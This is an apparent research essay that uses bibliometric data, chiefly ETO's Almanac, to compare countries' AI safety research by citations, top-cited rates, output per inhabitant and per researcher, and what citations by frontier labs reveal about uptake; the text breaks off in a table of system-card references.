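If "highly cited" means at least ten citations, the group's rate is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, whether its most-cited paper has 14 citations or 114. The rate is therefore steadier than the mean, but it ignores how far each paper is above or below the threshold. A paper with ten citations counts the same as one with thousands.

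Fair comparisons have to allow for a paper's field as well as its age. According to Waltman, biochemistry papers get roughly ten times as many citations as mathematics papers. Analysts correct for both by dividing a paper's citations by *e*, the average for all papers from the same field and year:

normalised score = *c* ÷ *e*

A score of 1 is average. There are two ways to combine the scores of a group, and they can disagree. In Waltman's example, the five papers come from different fields and years:

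| Paper | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 14 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected citations | 21 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Normalised score | 0.67 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The five scores average 1.07, slightly better than expected. But dividing the group's total citations (30) by the expected total (34) gives 0.88, which is worse than expected. Most specialists prefer to average the scores, and for whole countries the two methods usually give similar results.

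To normalise a top-cited rate, an analyst sets a separate citation threshold for each field and year, so that the same percentage of papers passes in each. ETO's Almanac sets a threshold for each year but treats AI safety as a single field, so its top-cited rates correct for a paper's age but not its subject. It doesn't adjust its mean citation counts for either.

### The Almanac's figures

ETO publishes each country's citations per paper, its number of top-cited papers and the average citations of those papers. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures and the paper totals.

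| Country | Citations per paper | Top-cited papers | Top-cited rate | Citations per paper, excluding top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 50.9 | 230 | 19.4% | 17.6 |
| United States | 48.1 | 1,643 | 13.9% | 17.9 |
| Canada | 39.8 | 209 | 14.1% | 15.6 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 313 | 12.7% | 15.9 |
| China | 35.5 | 916 | 13.5% | 14.2 |
| Germany | 32.3 | 264 | 10.2% | 14.7 |
| France | 32.0 | 99 or fewer | 8.5% or less | unknown |
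| Italy | 25.5 | 100 | 9.6% | 14.2 |

France isn't among the ten countries with the most top-cited papers, so it has at most 99, the count for tenth-placed South Korea. Germany, France and Italy together have at most 463 top-cited papers out of 4,794, or 9.7%.

The American lead over Germany is 49% by mean citations and 36% by the top-cited rate. The lead is larger by the mean because top-cited American papers average 235 citations and top-cited German ones 187. Among the remaining papers, which are the great majority in both countries, the American lead is only 22%.

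The gap of 15.8 citations per paper has three parts. If Germany had the same share of top-cited papers as the United States and nothing else changed, its mean would rise by 6.4. Raising the average of its top-cited papers to the American level would add another 6.7, and doing the same for its other papers would add the last 2.8. (The parts sum to 15.9 because of rounding.) More than four-fifths of the gap comes from the United States having a larger share of top-cited papers and more citations per top-cited paper.

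Britain's lead over Germany, by contrast, is larger on the top-cited rate (24%) than on the mean (17%).

These percentages represent fairly small numbers of papers. At the American rate, Germany would have had about 95 more top-cited papers over six years, and at the British rate about 64 more. The British and German rates differ by 2.5 percentage points, which is probably not just luck, since chance alone would typically move the difference by about 0.9 points. The German and Italian rates are too close to tell which is higher.

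### Why most large producers are above 10%

Only a tenth of all safety papers can be top-cited, yet five of the eight countries in the table have rates well above 10%. The eight countries that appear in both of ETO's top-ten lists, including India at 4.3%, have a combined rate of 12.7%.

Papers with no known country probably account for some of this. They help set the worldwide threshold, but they don't lower any country's rate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 papers have no country, and only 12 of those are top-cited. The 700 papers with a country then include the other 88 top-cited papers, a rate of 12.6%. Papers with incomplete records may well have few citations, since many will come from obscure outlets, but ETO publishes no figures for them.

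Whole counting also raises the rates. Waltman reports that papers with authors in several countries get more citations on average, and these are the papers that count more than once. For example, suppose two countries each produce 40 papers alone, 3 of them top-cited, and they produce another 20 together, 4 of them top-cited. Overall, 10 of the 100 papers are top-cited. But each country gets credit for 60 papers, 7 of them top-cited, so both have a rate of 11.7%.

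Germany's 10.2% is therefore about average for all safety papers but below average for the large producers.

### Universities and companies

Averages for single institutions depend even more on a few papers. Carnegie Mellon's safety papers average 90.3 citations, more than three times the Technical University of Munich's 27.5. A single paper with 10,000 citations would add 15 to Carnegie Mellon's average but less than 1 to America's.

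Carnegie Mellon has 126 top-cited papers, 19.5% of its total, and they average 366 citations. Its other papers average 23.6. ETO doesn't give Munich's number of top-cited papers, but if Munich's top-cited papers and its other papers each matched the German averages, about 25 of its 340 papers, or 7%, would be top-cited. Munich would then trail Carnegie Mellon in its share of top-cited papers as well as in how often its best papers are cited.

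No European institution, British or continental, is among the ten with the most top-cited papers. Seven of the ten are American, two are Chinese and the other is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The University of Washington is tenth with 73 such papers, so Oxford and Cambridge have at most 73 each. Oxford was in the top ten in ETO's figures for 2018–2023, before the database revision.

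This ranking is by number of papers, so it favours large institutions. A small group in Zurich or Tübingen could have a better rate than Carnegie Mellon and still not appear.

### Age and labelling errors

American output grew more slowly than German output, so American papers are older on average and have had more time to collect citations. But if output in both countries grew at a steady rate, the difference in average age is only about two and a half months. If a typical paper from 2019 had ten times as many citations as one from 2024, with the number falling evenly in between, age would make America's mean only 8% higher than Germany's. The United States is still 36% ahead on the top-cited rate, which compares papers from the same year.

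Age matters much more for China, whose output more than quadrupled. On the same assumptions, age alone would put the American mean 25% above the Chinese one. The actual lead is 35%, but the top-cited rates are nearly equal, at 13.9% for the United States and 13.5% for China.

Germany's rate could also be too low because ETO's model mislabels industrial papers with few citations as safety research, which would add to the German total without adding any top-cited papers. For this to explain the whole gap with the United States, about 690 of Germany's 2,588 papers would have to be mislabelled, none of them top-cited, and the American total would have to be free of such errors. ETO's model is imprecise enough that 690 errors are quite possible, but it is unlikely to have made none in the American total, so mislabelling probably explains only part of the gap.

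### Subject and type of paper

Countries might have different shares of top-cited papers because they work on different subjects. Suppose 20% of safety papers on language models are top-cited, but only 8% of papers on everything else. Then 49% of American papers and 18% of German papers would have to be about language models to explain the two countries' rates. A difference that large is possible, but ETO has no figures by subject to confirm it.

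The closest evidence is from research on language processing. *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (Rungta, Singh and colleagues, 2022) counted citations between about 70,000 papers from the field's main archive. It identified each paper's country from the paper's text, and in a check of 1,000 papers the result was exactly right for 84.5%.

To see whether subject explained the gaps, they compared median citations in ten research areas (the median is the middle paper's count, so a few highly cited papers hardly affect it). The American median was above the overall median in all ten areas, and the British median was above it in five. In three areas where the United States and China published similar numbers of papers, the American median was three or four citations higher than the Chinese one.

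Rungta and colleagues also compared papers from the same venue, which roughly controls for quality because the same reviewing standards apply to all of them. American papers were above the median in all 13 venues, British papers in 10 and German papers in 6. As in the Almanac, Germany was about average and ranked behind the United States and Britain, in that order.

Neither comparison is perfect, because the areas were based on pairs of words in titles and a venue accepts both outstanding and borderline papers. The data also end in January 2022, before most of the recent work on language model safety. Still, the results make it less likely that subject alone explains the gap in AI safety.

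The Bosch figures also count against the version of the subject explanation in which Germany does worse because it does more industrial research. Bosch's 93 safety papers average 59.6 citations, nearly twice the figure for Germany as a whole and more than IBM's 45.

The type of paper may matter too, since survey articles, which review other people's work, tend to get more citations than ordinary articles. Waltman describes how analysts often compare the two types separately, but the Almanac combines them. A country whose researchers write many surveys could therefore have a high citation rate without producing more new results. This might be one reason for Australia's surprising lead, though ETO publishes nothing that could be used to test this.

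Language may also affect average citation counts. ETO includes articles written in German or French if they have an English abstract, but fewer researchers can read them than articles in English. Such articles would lower the averages of Germany, France and Italy but hardly affect those of Britain or the United States.

### Famous laboratories

Google's 363 safety papers average 199.5 citations. If they all count as American, they make up 3% of American papers and 13% of American citations. Removing them would lower the American mean from 48.1 to 43.3, and removing Microsoft's papers too would lower it to about 42.

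Google and Microsoft could therefore account for up to 40% of the gap with Germany. The true figure is probably lower, because some German papers also have co-authors from these companies, and a fair comparison would remove those papers too. Even then, American papers without co-authors from either company would have a clear lead over German ones.

Papers from famous laboratories might get more citations because they are more useful, or because people notice the name. *How Does Author Affiliation Affect Preprint Citation Count?* tried to separate these two explanations by comparing 36,628 biology preprints with their published versions. Both versions contained nearly the same research, so their quality should have been similar. But readers of a preprint can't rely on a journal's reviewers, so they may pay more attention to where the authors work.

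The comparison used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one party has everything. Between institutions, it was 0.23 for preprints and 0.12 for published versions; between countries, 0.18 and 0.10. Some of the difference may be noise, because many preprints had no citations at all and small numbers produce uneven averages. But one would expect these results if readers use an author's institution as a sign of quality.

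AI safety researchers rely heavily on preprints, so this effect could matter in their field. It wouldn't necessarily hurt all of continental Europe, since Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden ranked higher for preprints than for published versions, as did the United States and Britain. Switzerland, Italy and Austria ranked lower.

Co-authors in famous places may also raise a country's average, but Britain's lead over Germany probably doesn't depend entirely on them. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* found that Britain had the most citations per paper even among papers with no foreign co-authors. This is weak evidence about AI safety research, because the analysis covers only journal articles with at least 100 citations. Its search also seems to have picked up papers on artificial insemination, also abbreviated "AI", since two of the ten most common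 journals are about dairy science and animal reproduction.

### Who cites whom

Researchers tend to cite work from their own country. Deng, Ma and Liu (2026) measured this in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, using some 45 million publications from all sciences. They compared the real citations with a randomly shuffled version that kept the number each paper gave and received and the years involved. In all five countries they examined, including the United States, Britain and Germany, researchers cited domestic work more often than in the shuffled version.

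Even if researchers in every country preferred domestic papers equally strongly, citation counts would favour large countries, because their papers have more potential readers at home. Suppose everyone is twice as likely to cite a domestic paper as an equally good foreign one. The United States has 21% of safety papers and Germany 5%, so if an American and a German paper would each get 100 citations without any preference, the American paper would get 121 with it and the German one 105, a 15% advantage. The advantage would be 24% with shares of 34% and 8%, which would apply if 39% of safety papers had no known country.

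The real preference may be weaker. *On the relation between the degree of internationalization of cited and citing* (2021) mentions an earlier finding that European papers are 39% more likely to cite a random European paper than a random American one. If preferences within each country were about that strong, the American advantage over Germany would be 6% to 10%.

That leaves most of the 49% gap in the means unexplained, but researchers outside the United States may add to it. Deng and colleagues describe earlier research which found that all countries cite American papers more than one would expect. This could be because of America's prestige, or because American researchers lead many fields and others are citing the best available work. Deng and colleagues point out the same problem with their own measure, because when a country leads a field, much of the most relevant literature is its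 own.

Habits like these should affect AI research in general, not just safety, and we can check this with ETO's earlier figures. A region's top-cited rate is its share of top-cited papers divided by its share of all papers, times 10%.

| Papers | European share of all / top-cited | American share of all / top-cited | European rate | American rate | American ÷ European rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
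| All AI, 2017–2022 | 17% / 19% | 18% / 36% | 11.2% | 20.0% | 1.8 |
| AI safety, 2017–2022 | 19% / 15% | 40% / 58% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 1.8 |
| AI safety, 2018–2023 | 18% / 17% | 30% / 44% | 9.4% | 14.7% | 1.6 |

The first row comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory's article on AI research as a whole, the second from its article on safety, and the third from its update a year later. "Europe" may include Britain in all three.

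Europe's gap with the United States was about the same in safety as in AI as a whole. Europe's rate was above 10% in AI and below it in safety because American papers, which have high citation rates, made up much more of the safety field and raised the threshold for everyone. The gap therefore probably comes from something that affects all of AI, such as citation habits, famous institutions, money or the general quality of research, rather than from continental researchers' distance from the safety community in London and the Bay Area.

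The gap seems to have narrowed in the third row. ETO warns that the change may not be meaningful, since its figures are estimates.

### Do citations measure quality?

American safety research could also be better on average, but citations alone can't show whether it is. Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019), in *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*, divide quality into soundness, originality, scientific value and value to society. They conclude that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, and find no evidence that citations reflect the other aspects. Those aspects matter a lot in safety research. A paper showing that a popular defence doesn't work needs to be sound above all, and a careful test of a car's software may be valuable to society without interesting many academics.

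Nobody can observe scientific quality directly, which *Science of science* (2022) calls the fundamental problem of research evaluation. The best available substitute is expert judgement. In Britain's national research assessment, panels of academics grade work from every university. *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* (2018) cites an official study that compared the grades of individual publications in the 2014 assessment with their citations, adjusted for field. The correlations were about 0.2 to 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a later analysis of 34 subject areas, *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5. It also found no number of citations above which every article was excellent, so a list of top-cited papers can include weaker ones.

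Correlations this low make citations a poor guide to any one paper. The low correlations matter less for a country with thousands of papers, because random errors mostly cancel out in an average. If Germany and America each have some excellent papers that go unnoticed and some mediocre ones that become famous, the national averages can still reflect a real difference in quality. But errors that favour one country don't cancel out, however many papers there are. Home preference, famous names and the advantage of writing in English all seem to favour the United States over Germany.

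Expert grades could show how much of the citation gap is due to quality. Reviewers would grade a random sample of German, British and American safety papers on the same subjects and from the same years, with the authors' names and institutions removed. If the German papers scored as well as the American ones, something other than quality would have to explain the gap. Nobody appears to have done this for AI safety.

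## Output per person and per researcher

In the Almanac, the United States has 4.6 times as many safety papers as Germany, but it also has four times as many inhabitants. Dividing by population adjusts for that difference. Dividing by the number of researchers instead measures how productive they are, but the result depends heavily on who counts as a researcher.

### Papers per million inhabitants

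Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications on artificial intelligence per million people* (2026) divides Georgetown's national counts of AI papers by population. The table below does the same for ETO's safety papers from 2019 to 2024. Stanford HAI gives the number of AI authors and inventors in each country both as a total and per 100,000 inhabitants, and the table uses the populations implied by those two figures.

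| Country | Population (millions) | Safety papers per million | Top-cited safety papers per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 27.2 | 43.6 | 8.5 |
| Canada | 41.3 | 36.0 | 5.1 |
| United Kingdom | 69.2 | 35.7 | 4.5 |
| United States | 340.1 | 34.8 | 4.8 |
| Germany | 83.5 | 31.0 | 3.2 |
| Italy | 59.0 | 17.8 | 1.7 |
| France | 68.5 | 16.9 | 1.4 or less |

Most of the gap between the United States and Germany comes from population: the American lead is 357% in total papers but 12% in papers per person. Germany would need about 320 more papers over six years to match the American rate. The rates for Canada, Britain and the United States are too close to rank. France and Italy have about half the American rate, so population alone doesn't explain their low totals.

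Germany, France and Italy together have between 4,362 and 4,794 distinct papers, depending on how many are collaborations between these countries. That is 21 to 23 per million inhabitants, so the American rate is 53% to 68% higher.

Germany looks weaker on other measures. The United States has 53% more top-cited papers per inhabitant than Germany. Dividing the credit for international papers also widens the gap in total papers per inhabitant, to 33% if safety papers follow the pattern that Waltman and van Eck found across all sciences. The United States would then have about 29 papers per million people, Britain 24 and Germany 22. In Stanford's count of six conferences for 2024, as first published, the United States had 2.0 papers per million and Germany and Britain about 1.0 each. Germany is therefore close to the United States per inhabitant only with a broad definition of safety and whole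 counting.

The countries with the highest rates may not be in the table, because the Almanac lists only the ten largest totals. Switzerland, with about nine million people, would match the American rate with 315 papers, and the Netherlands would need about 630. Switzerland could have as many as 931 papers, or 103 per million, and still not appear in the table.

### How much of each country's AI research is about safety

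A country can have many safety papers per inhabitant because it does a lot of AI research, or because its AI researchers work on safety more often than others do. A specialisation index separates the two:

specialisation = (country's safety papers ÷ country's AI papers) ÷ (world's safety papers ÷ world's AI papers)

An index above 1 means that safety makes up a larger share of the country's AI research than of the world's. ETO counts 459,932 AI papers for China from 2019 to 2024, 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million worldwide. About 56,000 of those, or 3.0%, are safety papers. Germany's 2,588 safety papers are 3.9% of its 66,723 AI papers, so its index is 3.9% ÷ 3.0%, or about 1.3.

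| Country | AI papers per million inhabitants | Safety share of AI papers | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 769 | 4.5% | 1.5 |
| Germany | 799 | 3.9% | 1.3 |
| Canada | 1,070 | 3.4% | 1.1 |
| United Kingdom | 1,115 | 3.2% | 1.1 |
| France | 590 | 2.9% | 0.9 |
| Italy | 716 | 2.5% | 0.8 |

Germany specialises in safety more than Britain does, but Britain has more safety papers per inhabitant because it publishes 40% more AI papers per inhabitant. Italy publishes nearly as much AI research per inhabitant as the United States, so its low safety output comes almost entirely from its choice of topics. France is low on both AI output per inhabitant and specialisation in safety. China scores 0.5 and India 0.4.

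ETO lists France's CNRS as a single organisation with 11,686 AI papers, so its absence from the ten largest producers of safety papers can't be the result of ETO splitting it into separate laboratories. CNRS has at most 326 safety papers, less than 3% of its AI papers. The Technical University of Munich isn't among the ten largest producers of AI papers, so it has at most 8,471, and safety makes up at least 4% of them.

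In ETO's earlier data for 2017 to 2022, the United States' share of AI safety papers was 2.2 times its share of all AI papers. The ratio for Europe, possibly including Britain, was 1.1. ETO has since revised its database, and the current data give a ratio of 1.5 for the United States and 1.1 for Germany, France and Italy together. The United States therefore still concentrates on safety more than these three countries do, though less than the earlier data suggested.

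Whole counting and missing affiliations distort the index less than the totals. They affect both a country's safety papers and its AI papers, so their effects largely cancel out unless safety papers are unusually international or have unusually poor records.

Labelling errors can make countries look more alike than they are. If ETO's model wrongly labels 1% of non-safety AI papers as safety research in every country, it adds about one percentage point to every country's safety share. Without those errors, the American share would be 3.6% and the Italian share 1.5%, and the ratio between them would rise from 1.8 to 2.4. Britain would drop from slightly above the United States in safety papers per million people to about 10% below it, because it publishes so many AI papers per inhabitant.

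Only 1.25% of Indian AI papers have the safety label. If the rate of such errors is the same everywhere, it can't be much higher than that, even if all of India's safety papers are mislabelled. At that rate, about 60% of the Almanac's 56,000 safety papers would be correctly labelled. The rate elsewhere could be higher if India's researchers tend to write about subjects that the model rarely mislabels as safety.

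### Papers per AI researcher

Stanford HAI gets its figures on AI authors and inventors from Zeki, a company that identifies people outside China from visible work such as research papers, datasets and new models. Dividing safety papers by these figures produces a very different order:

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Safety papers per 1,000 | Safety papers per 1,000 with a PhD | AI papers of all kinds per person |
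|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 6,280 | 148 | 415 | 9.1 |
| Australia | 14,540 | 82 | 162 | 2.8 or fewer |
| Italy | 13,230 | 79 | 233 | 3.2 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 72 | 141 | 2.2 |
| France | 18,820 | 62 | 151 | 2.1 |
| United States | 220,520 | 54 | 128 | 1.2 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 53 | 206 | 1.4 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 47 | 129 | 1.4 |

Italy and France have half the American output per inhabitant but more output per researcher. Germany and the United States are level per researcher, but Germany is 62% ahead if only people with doctorates count. Only 26% of the people Zeki identifies in Germany have a PhD, compared with 42% in the United States and 51% in Britain. Some of those without one may be doctoral students, who write many papers before they get the degree.

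The last column suggests that these differences reflect Zeki's coverage more than productivity. Japanese researchers probably don't write nearly eight times as many AI papers each as Americans do. Zeki more likely misses many Japanese authors, and its American figure may include many people who build models or file patents but seldom publish. Italy's high rate is doubtful for the same reason. The dates also don't match, since the papers are from 2019 to 2024 and the researcher counts are from 2025.

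Other counts of AI workers track research even less closely. LinkedIn's figures, which Stanford HAI also uses, include anyone who lists at least two AI engineering skills or has ever had an AI job. They can therefore include programmers who have never written a paper and miss professors who don't have a LinkedIn profile.

### Papers per researcher in any field

Governments count researchers too, usually in full-time equivalents. In an example from AllThatStats, a statistics site, someone who spends 40% of their time on research and development counts as 0.4. This accounts for part-time work, but the official totals cover every field from medicine to history.

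Eurostat's *R&D personnel* (2026) gives two figures for the number of full-time-equivalent researchers in the EU in 2024, 2.15 million and 2.21 million. Germany, France and Italy alone have at least 4,362 safety papers, so the EU has at least 2.0 safety papers per 1,000 researchers. China has 2.2, based on its 3.01 million researchers in 2023.

ETO's earlier figures imply about 8,100 papers with European authors from 2018 to 2023. Even if they all came from the EU, the rate would be only 3.8 papers per 1,000 researchers. The United States would need 3.1 million researchers, more than China has, for its rate to be that low. It therefore probably produces far more papers per researcher than the EU.

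Output per researcher isn't a very informative measure. About 57% of the EU's researchers work in business, and the share is at least 60% in Germany and France. Many of them work on drugs, chemicals or engines. If a country's companies hire another thousand pharmaceutical chemists, the country will appear less productive in AI safety even though its safety research hasn't changed.

### Counting safety researchers

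The obvious denominator is the number of people who work on AI safety. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the best-known estimate, about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy. The figures for 2022 were 300 and 100.

McAleese started from a list of known safety organisations and estimated the number of staff at each from its website, LinkedIn and published work. The numbers are partly guesses. Readers pointed out that one organisation appeared twice and that the figure of 30 for Google DeepMind was probably too low. When a reader suggested some missing organisations, McAleese replied that they had never come up in the search.

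McAleese's count isn't broken down by country, but even its world total of 600 people shows why it can't be combined with ETO's Almanac. The Almanac's 56,000 papers over six years come to about 9,300 a year. If those 600 people had written them all without outside co-authors, they would have averaged more than 15 papers each per year. Most of the papers must therefore be by people McAleese didn't count.

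The same is true of the narrower set of papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. Its 954 searchable papers from 2026 work out to 1.6 per researcher, using McAleese's count of 600 technical researchers. Counting only the 150 linked to a listed organisation or funder gives 0.25.

This mismatch would distort a comparison between continental Europe and the Anglophone hubs. Lists of safety organisations lean towards American and British ones. A university group in Saarbrücken that studies attacks on image classifiers may not be on any list, but its papers count as safety research under ETO's broad definition. Counting the group's papers but not its researchers makes Europe's output per person look higher than it is.

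In this invented example, every safety researcher in both countries writes exactly one paper:

| | Hub country | Continental country |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at listed safety organisations | 400 | 40 |
| Safety researchers elsewhere, mostly at universities | 600 | 560 |
| Safety papers, broad definition | 1,000 | 600 |
| **All papers per safety researcher** | **1** | **1** |
| **All papers per listed researcher** | **2.5** | **15** |
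| **Listed organisations' papers per safety researcher** | **0.4** | **0.07** |

Researchers in the two countries are equally productive. If an analyst divides all the papers by the number of listed researchers, the continental country looks six times as productive as the hub country. If the analyst instead divides only the papers from listed organisations by the number of people who work on safety, the continental country looks a sixth as productive.

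The headcount therefore has to use the same definition of safety research as the paper count. One way is to count each author on the safety papers once. ETO's public list of safety papers in OpenAlex would be a starting point, though somebody would have to separate authors with the same name and fill in missing affiliations. This method also leaves out anyone who worked on safety for six years without publishing, so a country where many projects fail would look more productive than it is.

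### What a paper per researcher measures

Abramo and D'Angelo (2014) argue in *How do you define and measure research productivity?* that papers per researcher would be a poor measure of productivity, even with a perfect headcount. Economists define productivity as the value of output relative to its cost, so counting papers would make sense only if all papers were equally valuable. In a chapter for the OECD, Abramo and D'Angelo also criticise the common citation indicators for measuring output without accounting for inputs.

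Their alternative is called Fractional Scientific Strength:

productivity = (1 ÷ *w*) × (1 ÷ *t*) × sum over all papers of (*c* ÷ *e*) × *f*

Here *w* is the researcher's average yearly salary, *t* is the number of years worked, *c* is a paper's citations, *e* is the average number of citations for cited papers from the same field and year, and *f* is the researcher's share of the credit.

Suppose two researchers have the same salary and years of work. One has six papers, each with six authors and average citations, which gives 6 × 1 × 1/6 = 1. The other has two papers, each with two authors and 1.5 times the average citations, which gives 2 × 1.5 × 1/2 = 1.5. The second researcher has a third as many papers but is 50% more productive by this measure.

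Abramo and D'Angelo ranked Italian universities by their own measure and by papers per researcher, using work from 2006 to 2010. Across all the hard sciences, the two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.93, though one university was 20th by their measure and 34th by paper count. In mathematics and computer science, the correlation was only 0.78, the average university moved seven places out of 50, and five of the 13 universities in the top quarter dropped out of it.

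Dividing each paper's credit among its authors made a big difference in physics, where some papers have thousands of authors, but almost none in mathematics and computer science, where the correlation rose only to 0.79. So if AI safety resembles the rest of computer science, recounting the Almanac this way would still leave out much of what Abramo and D'Angelo mean by productivity. But their measure relies on citations, which seem to favour American authors for reasons other than quality.

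It also relies on assumptions that don't fit AI well. Abramo and D'Angelo usually have to assume that researchers in the same field have similar resources and spend similar amounts of time on research. But a researcher at Google can run experiments on far more computing power than one at an Italian university. If the Google researcher produces more, some of the difference may be due to the extra computing power.

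Comparing countries is harder still, because salaries, job titles and teaching duties differ. Abramo, Aksnes and D'Angelo (2019), in *Comparison of research productivity of Italian and Norwegian professors and universities*, made what they describe as the first attempt to apply the measure outside Italy. Both countries keep registers of individual academics, which many countries lack. The two systems classified fields so differently that Abramo and colleagues had to assign professors to fields based on the journals they published in. Italian professors must spend at least 350 hours a year on teaching and related work, while tenured staff at Norwegian research universities normally split their time equally between teaching and research.

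Professors in Norway and Italy had similar average productivity from 2011 to 2015, though Norway did better in mathematics and Italy in engineering. But Norway's databases leave out people who publish nothing, so the comparison covers only professors with at least one paper and misses any difference in how many never publish.

For AI safety, four other things affect the number of papers per head:

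- **Doctoral students.** The EU had about 721,000 of them in 2023, roughly 40% in science and technology. If a professor and 15 students publish 20 papers, that is 20 papers per professor but 1.25 per person.
- **Part-time effort.** Many university researchers write one or two safety papers among many on other subjects. Counting them as full safety researchers makes their country look unproductive, and leaving them out makes it look very productive.
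- **Team size.** If five researchers in Stuttgart write one paper together, Germany gets one paper from five people under whole counting. If five researchers in Zurich each join a different American team, Switzerland gets five papers from five people.
- **Unpublished work.** Some safety staff at frontier labs test models and build safeguards without writing papers. They belong in a headcount but add nothing to the paper count, which lowers the hubs' output per head.

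Averages also hide how uneven research output is. According to Abramo and colleagues, 23% of Italian professors produce 77% of the country's scientific advances. A philanthropist deciding whether to fund a group in Berlin or London would learn more from its members' research records than from either country's average.

### Papers written with AI

AI tools can help researchers write code, analyse results and draft text, which may let one person produce more papers. The Almanac's totals stop at 2024 and probably show little of this effect.

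In later data, a rise in papers per researcher could mean that people are doing more research or splitting the same amount into more papers. Splitting is less likely to inflate conference counts because reviewers reject most submissions, though a large increase in submissions could make their decisions less reliable.

AI seems unlikely to raise output equally everywhere, so it could change how countries rank. Tools that help with English may save more time for researchers in Milan than in Boston, while researchers at frontier labs can use new models before anyone else. Germany would match the United States in safety papers per inhabitant if AI increased German output by just 12% more than American output, even if German researchers had learned nothing more about making AI safe.

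## Whether citations by frontier labs show uptake

A country can publish many safety papers per head without any of them reaching the companies that train frontier models. One way to look for uptake is to check which papers those companies cite.

There is a good argument for treating citations by frontier labs as a sign of uptake. University researchers have many reasons to cite work they didn't need, because its author may review their next paper, sit on a hiring committee or cite them in return. Staff at a frontier lab depend much less on outside academics. They already have jobs and computing power, and no conference reviews their system cards. Researchers also tend to favour work from nearby, so if lab staff in San Francisco cite a group in Saarbrücken that they have never met, they probably found its work useful.

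Labs also have reasons besides flattery to cite a paper that nobody used. Their staff submit papers to conferences, where reviewers expect a survey of related work. A company may also look more trustworthy if it reports its score on a university's benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) than if it reports only the results of its own tests.

Labs also use few of the papers published, so even a low rate of citing unused papers can produce more citations than the used papers receive. In this invented example, continental Europe and the hubs each publish 1,000 safety papers, and the labs use 50 from each. Lab staff cite 60% of the papers they use. They also cite 4% of the continental papers they don't use and 12% of the hub papers they don't use, because they know more of the hub authors.

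| | Continental Europe | Hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Papers the labs use | 50 | 50 |
| Papers they use and cite | 30 | 30 |
| Papers they cite but don't use | 38 | 114 |
| **All papers they cite** | **68** | **144** |
| **Share of cited papers they use** | **44%** | **21%** |

The argument is partly right, because a citation raises the chance that the labs used a continental paper from 5% to 44%, and it is better evidence of use for a continental paper than for a hub paper. But a simple citation count makes the hubs look twice as influential, when the two sides have exactly the same influence. It also misses 20 papers on each side that the labs used without citing.

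### Five things a citation can mean

| Meaning | Typical case | Is it uptake? |
|---|---|---|
| Background | A lab paper's introduction lists earlier work on the subject | No |
| Comparison | Lab staff run a university's defence against attacks to show that their own works better | They ran a test, but rejected the defence |
| Benchmark | A developer runs a published test on its model and reports the score | Yes, though the score may not change anything else |
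| Method | A developer trains or protects a model with a published technique | Yes, if the model is one that people use |
| Acknowledged flaw | A developer credits outsiders with finding a weakness | Yes, if the developer then fixes it |

A single reference can have several of these meanings, and the context doesn't always make clear which apply. References to a method are often the hardest to interpret. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset for training models to follow trusted instructions over untrusted ones, such as commands that an attacker hides in a web page. All 13 authors list OpenAI as an affiliation. Training GPT-5-Mini on the dataset raised its average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1% and cut unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. These results show that the method worked on an experimental version of the model, but not whether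 customers received that version. If OpenAI's staff had tested a technique from a group in Vienna in the same way, their citation of the group's work would also leave it unclear whether the technique had reached customers.

Researchers have been sorting academic citations by purpose for decades. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of work from 2006 to 2018, suggests classifying citations as background, methodological, comparison, negational (disputing the earlier work) or perfunctory (mentioning it in passing). The review found that each new study tends to introduce its own categories, which makes results hard to compare.

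Software can sort citations on a large scale. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) used it to label the function of 134,127 citations in more than 20,000 papers on language processing. The paper also separated citations needed to understand a paper's contribution from those that only position the paper among other work.

Other researchers have tried to pick out the few references that made a real difference. *Measuring academic influence* (2015) defines an influential reference as one that inspired a new idea, method, experiment or research problem at the core of the citing paper. Estimates of how common such references are depend on who judges and by what standard:

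- According to an earlier study that *Measuring academic influence* describes, 18.9% of references supplied something essential, such as a definition or a tool, and 62.7% had no specific function.
- In *All Fingers are not Equal* (2016), the authors of a few selected papers rated about 16% of their own references as highly influential.
- The search engine Semantic Scholar marks a citation as influential if the citing paper uses or extends the earlier work. *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* (2024) found this mark on 824,002 of about 17.1 million citations to computer science papers, or 4.8%.
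- *Status drives how we cite* (2020) surveyed citing authors, who reported that 53.6% of their references had had a minor influence at most.

If lab papers are like other papers, between one in twenty and nearly half of their references reflect real influence. A citation in a system card is probably better evidence of uptake than one in a lab's conference paper. System cards have no related-work section, and a company usually names an outside paper in one because it ran the test in that paper.

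### References in two companies' system cards

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and xAI's cards for its Grok models show how the sorting works. The sample contains one complete list of 13 references from OpenAI and three references from xAI. It is tiny and not random, so it can't show how often frontier labs cite continental research.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the card for a family of models from July 2026, has these 13 references:

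| Source of the cited work | References | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | Mostly tests, for example of medical answers and fairness |
| OpenAI staff with many outside authors | 1 | Background on reading a model's written reasoning |
| Outside groups | 5 | Benchmarks |

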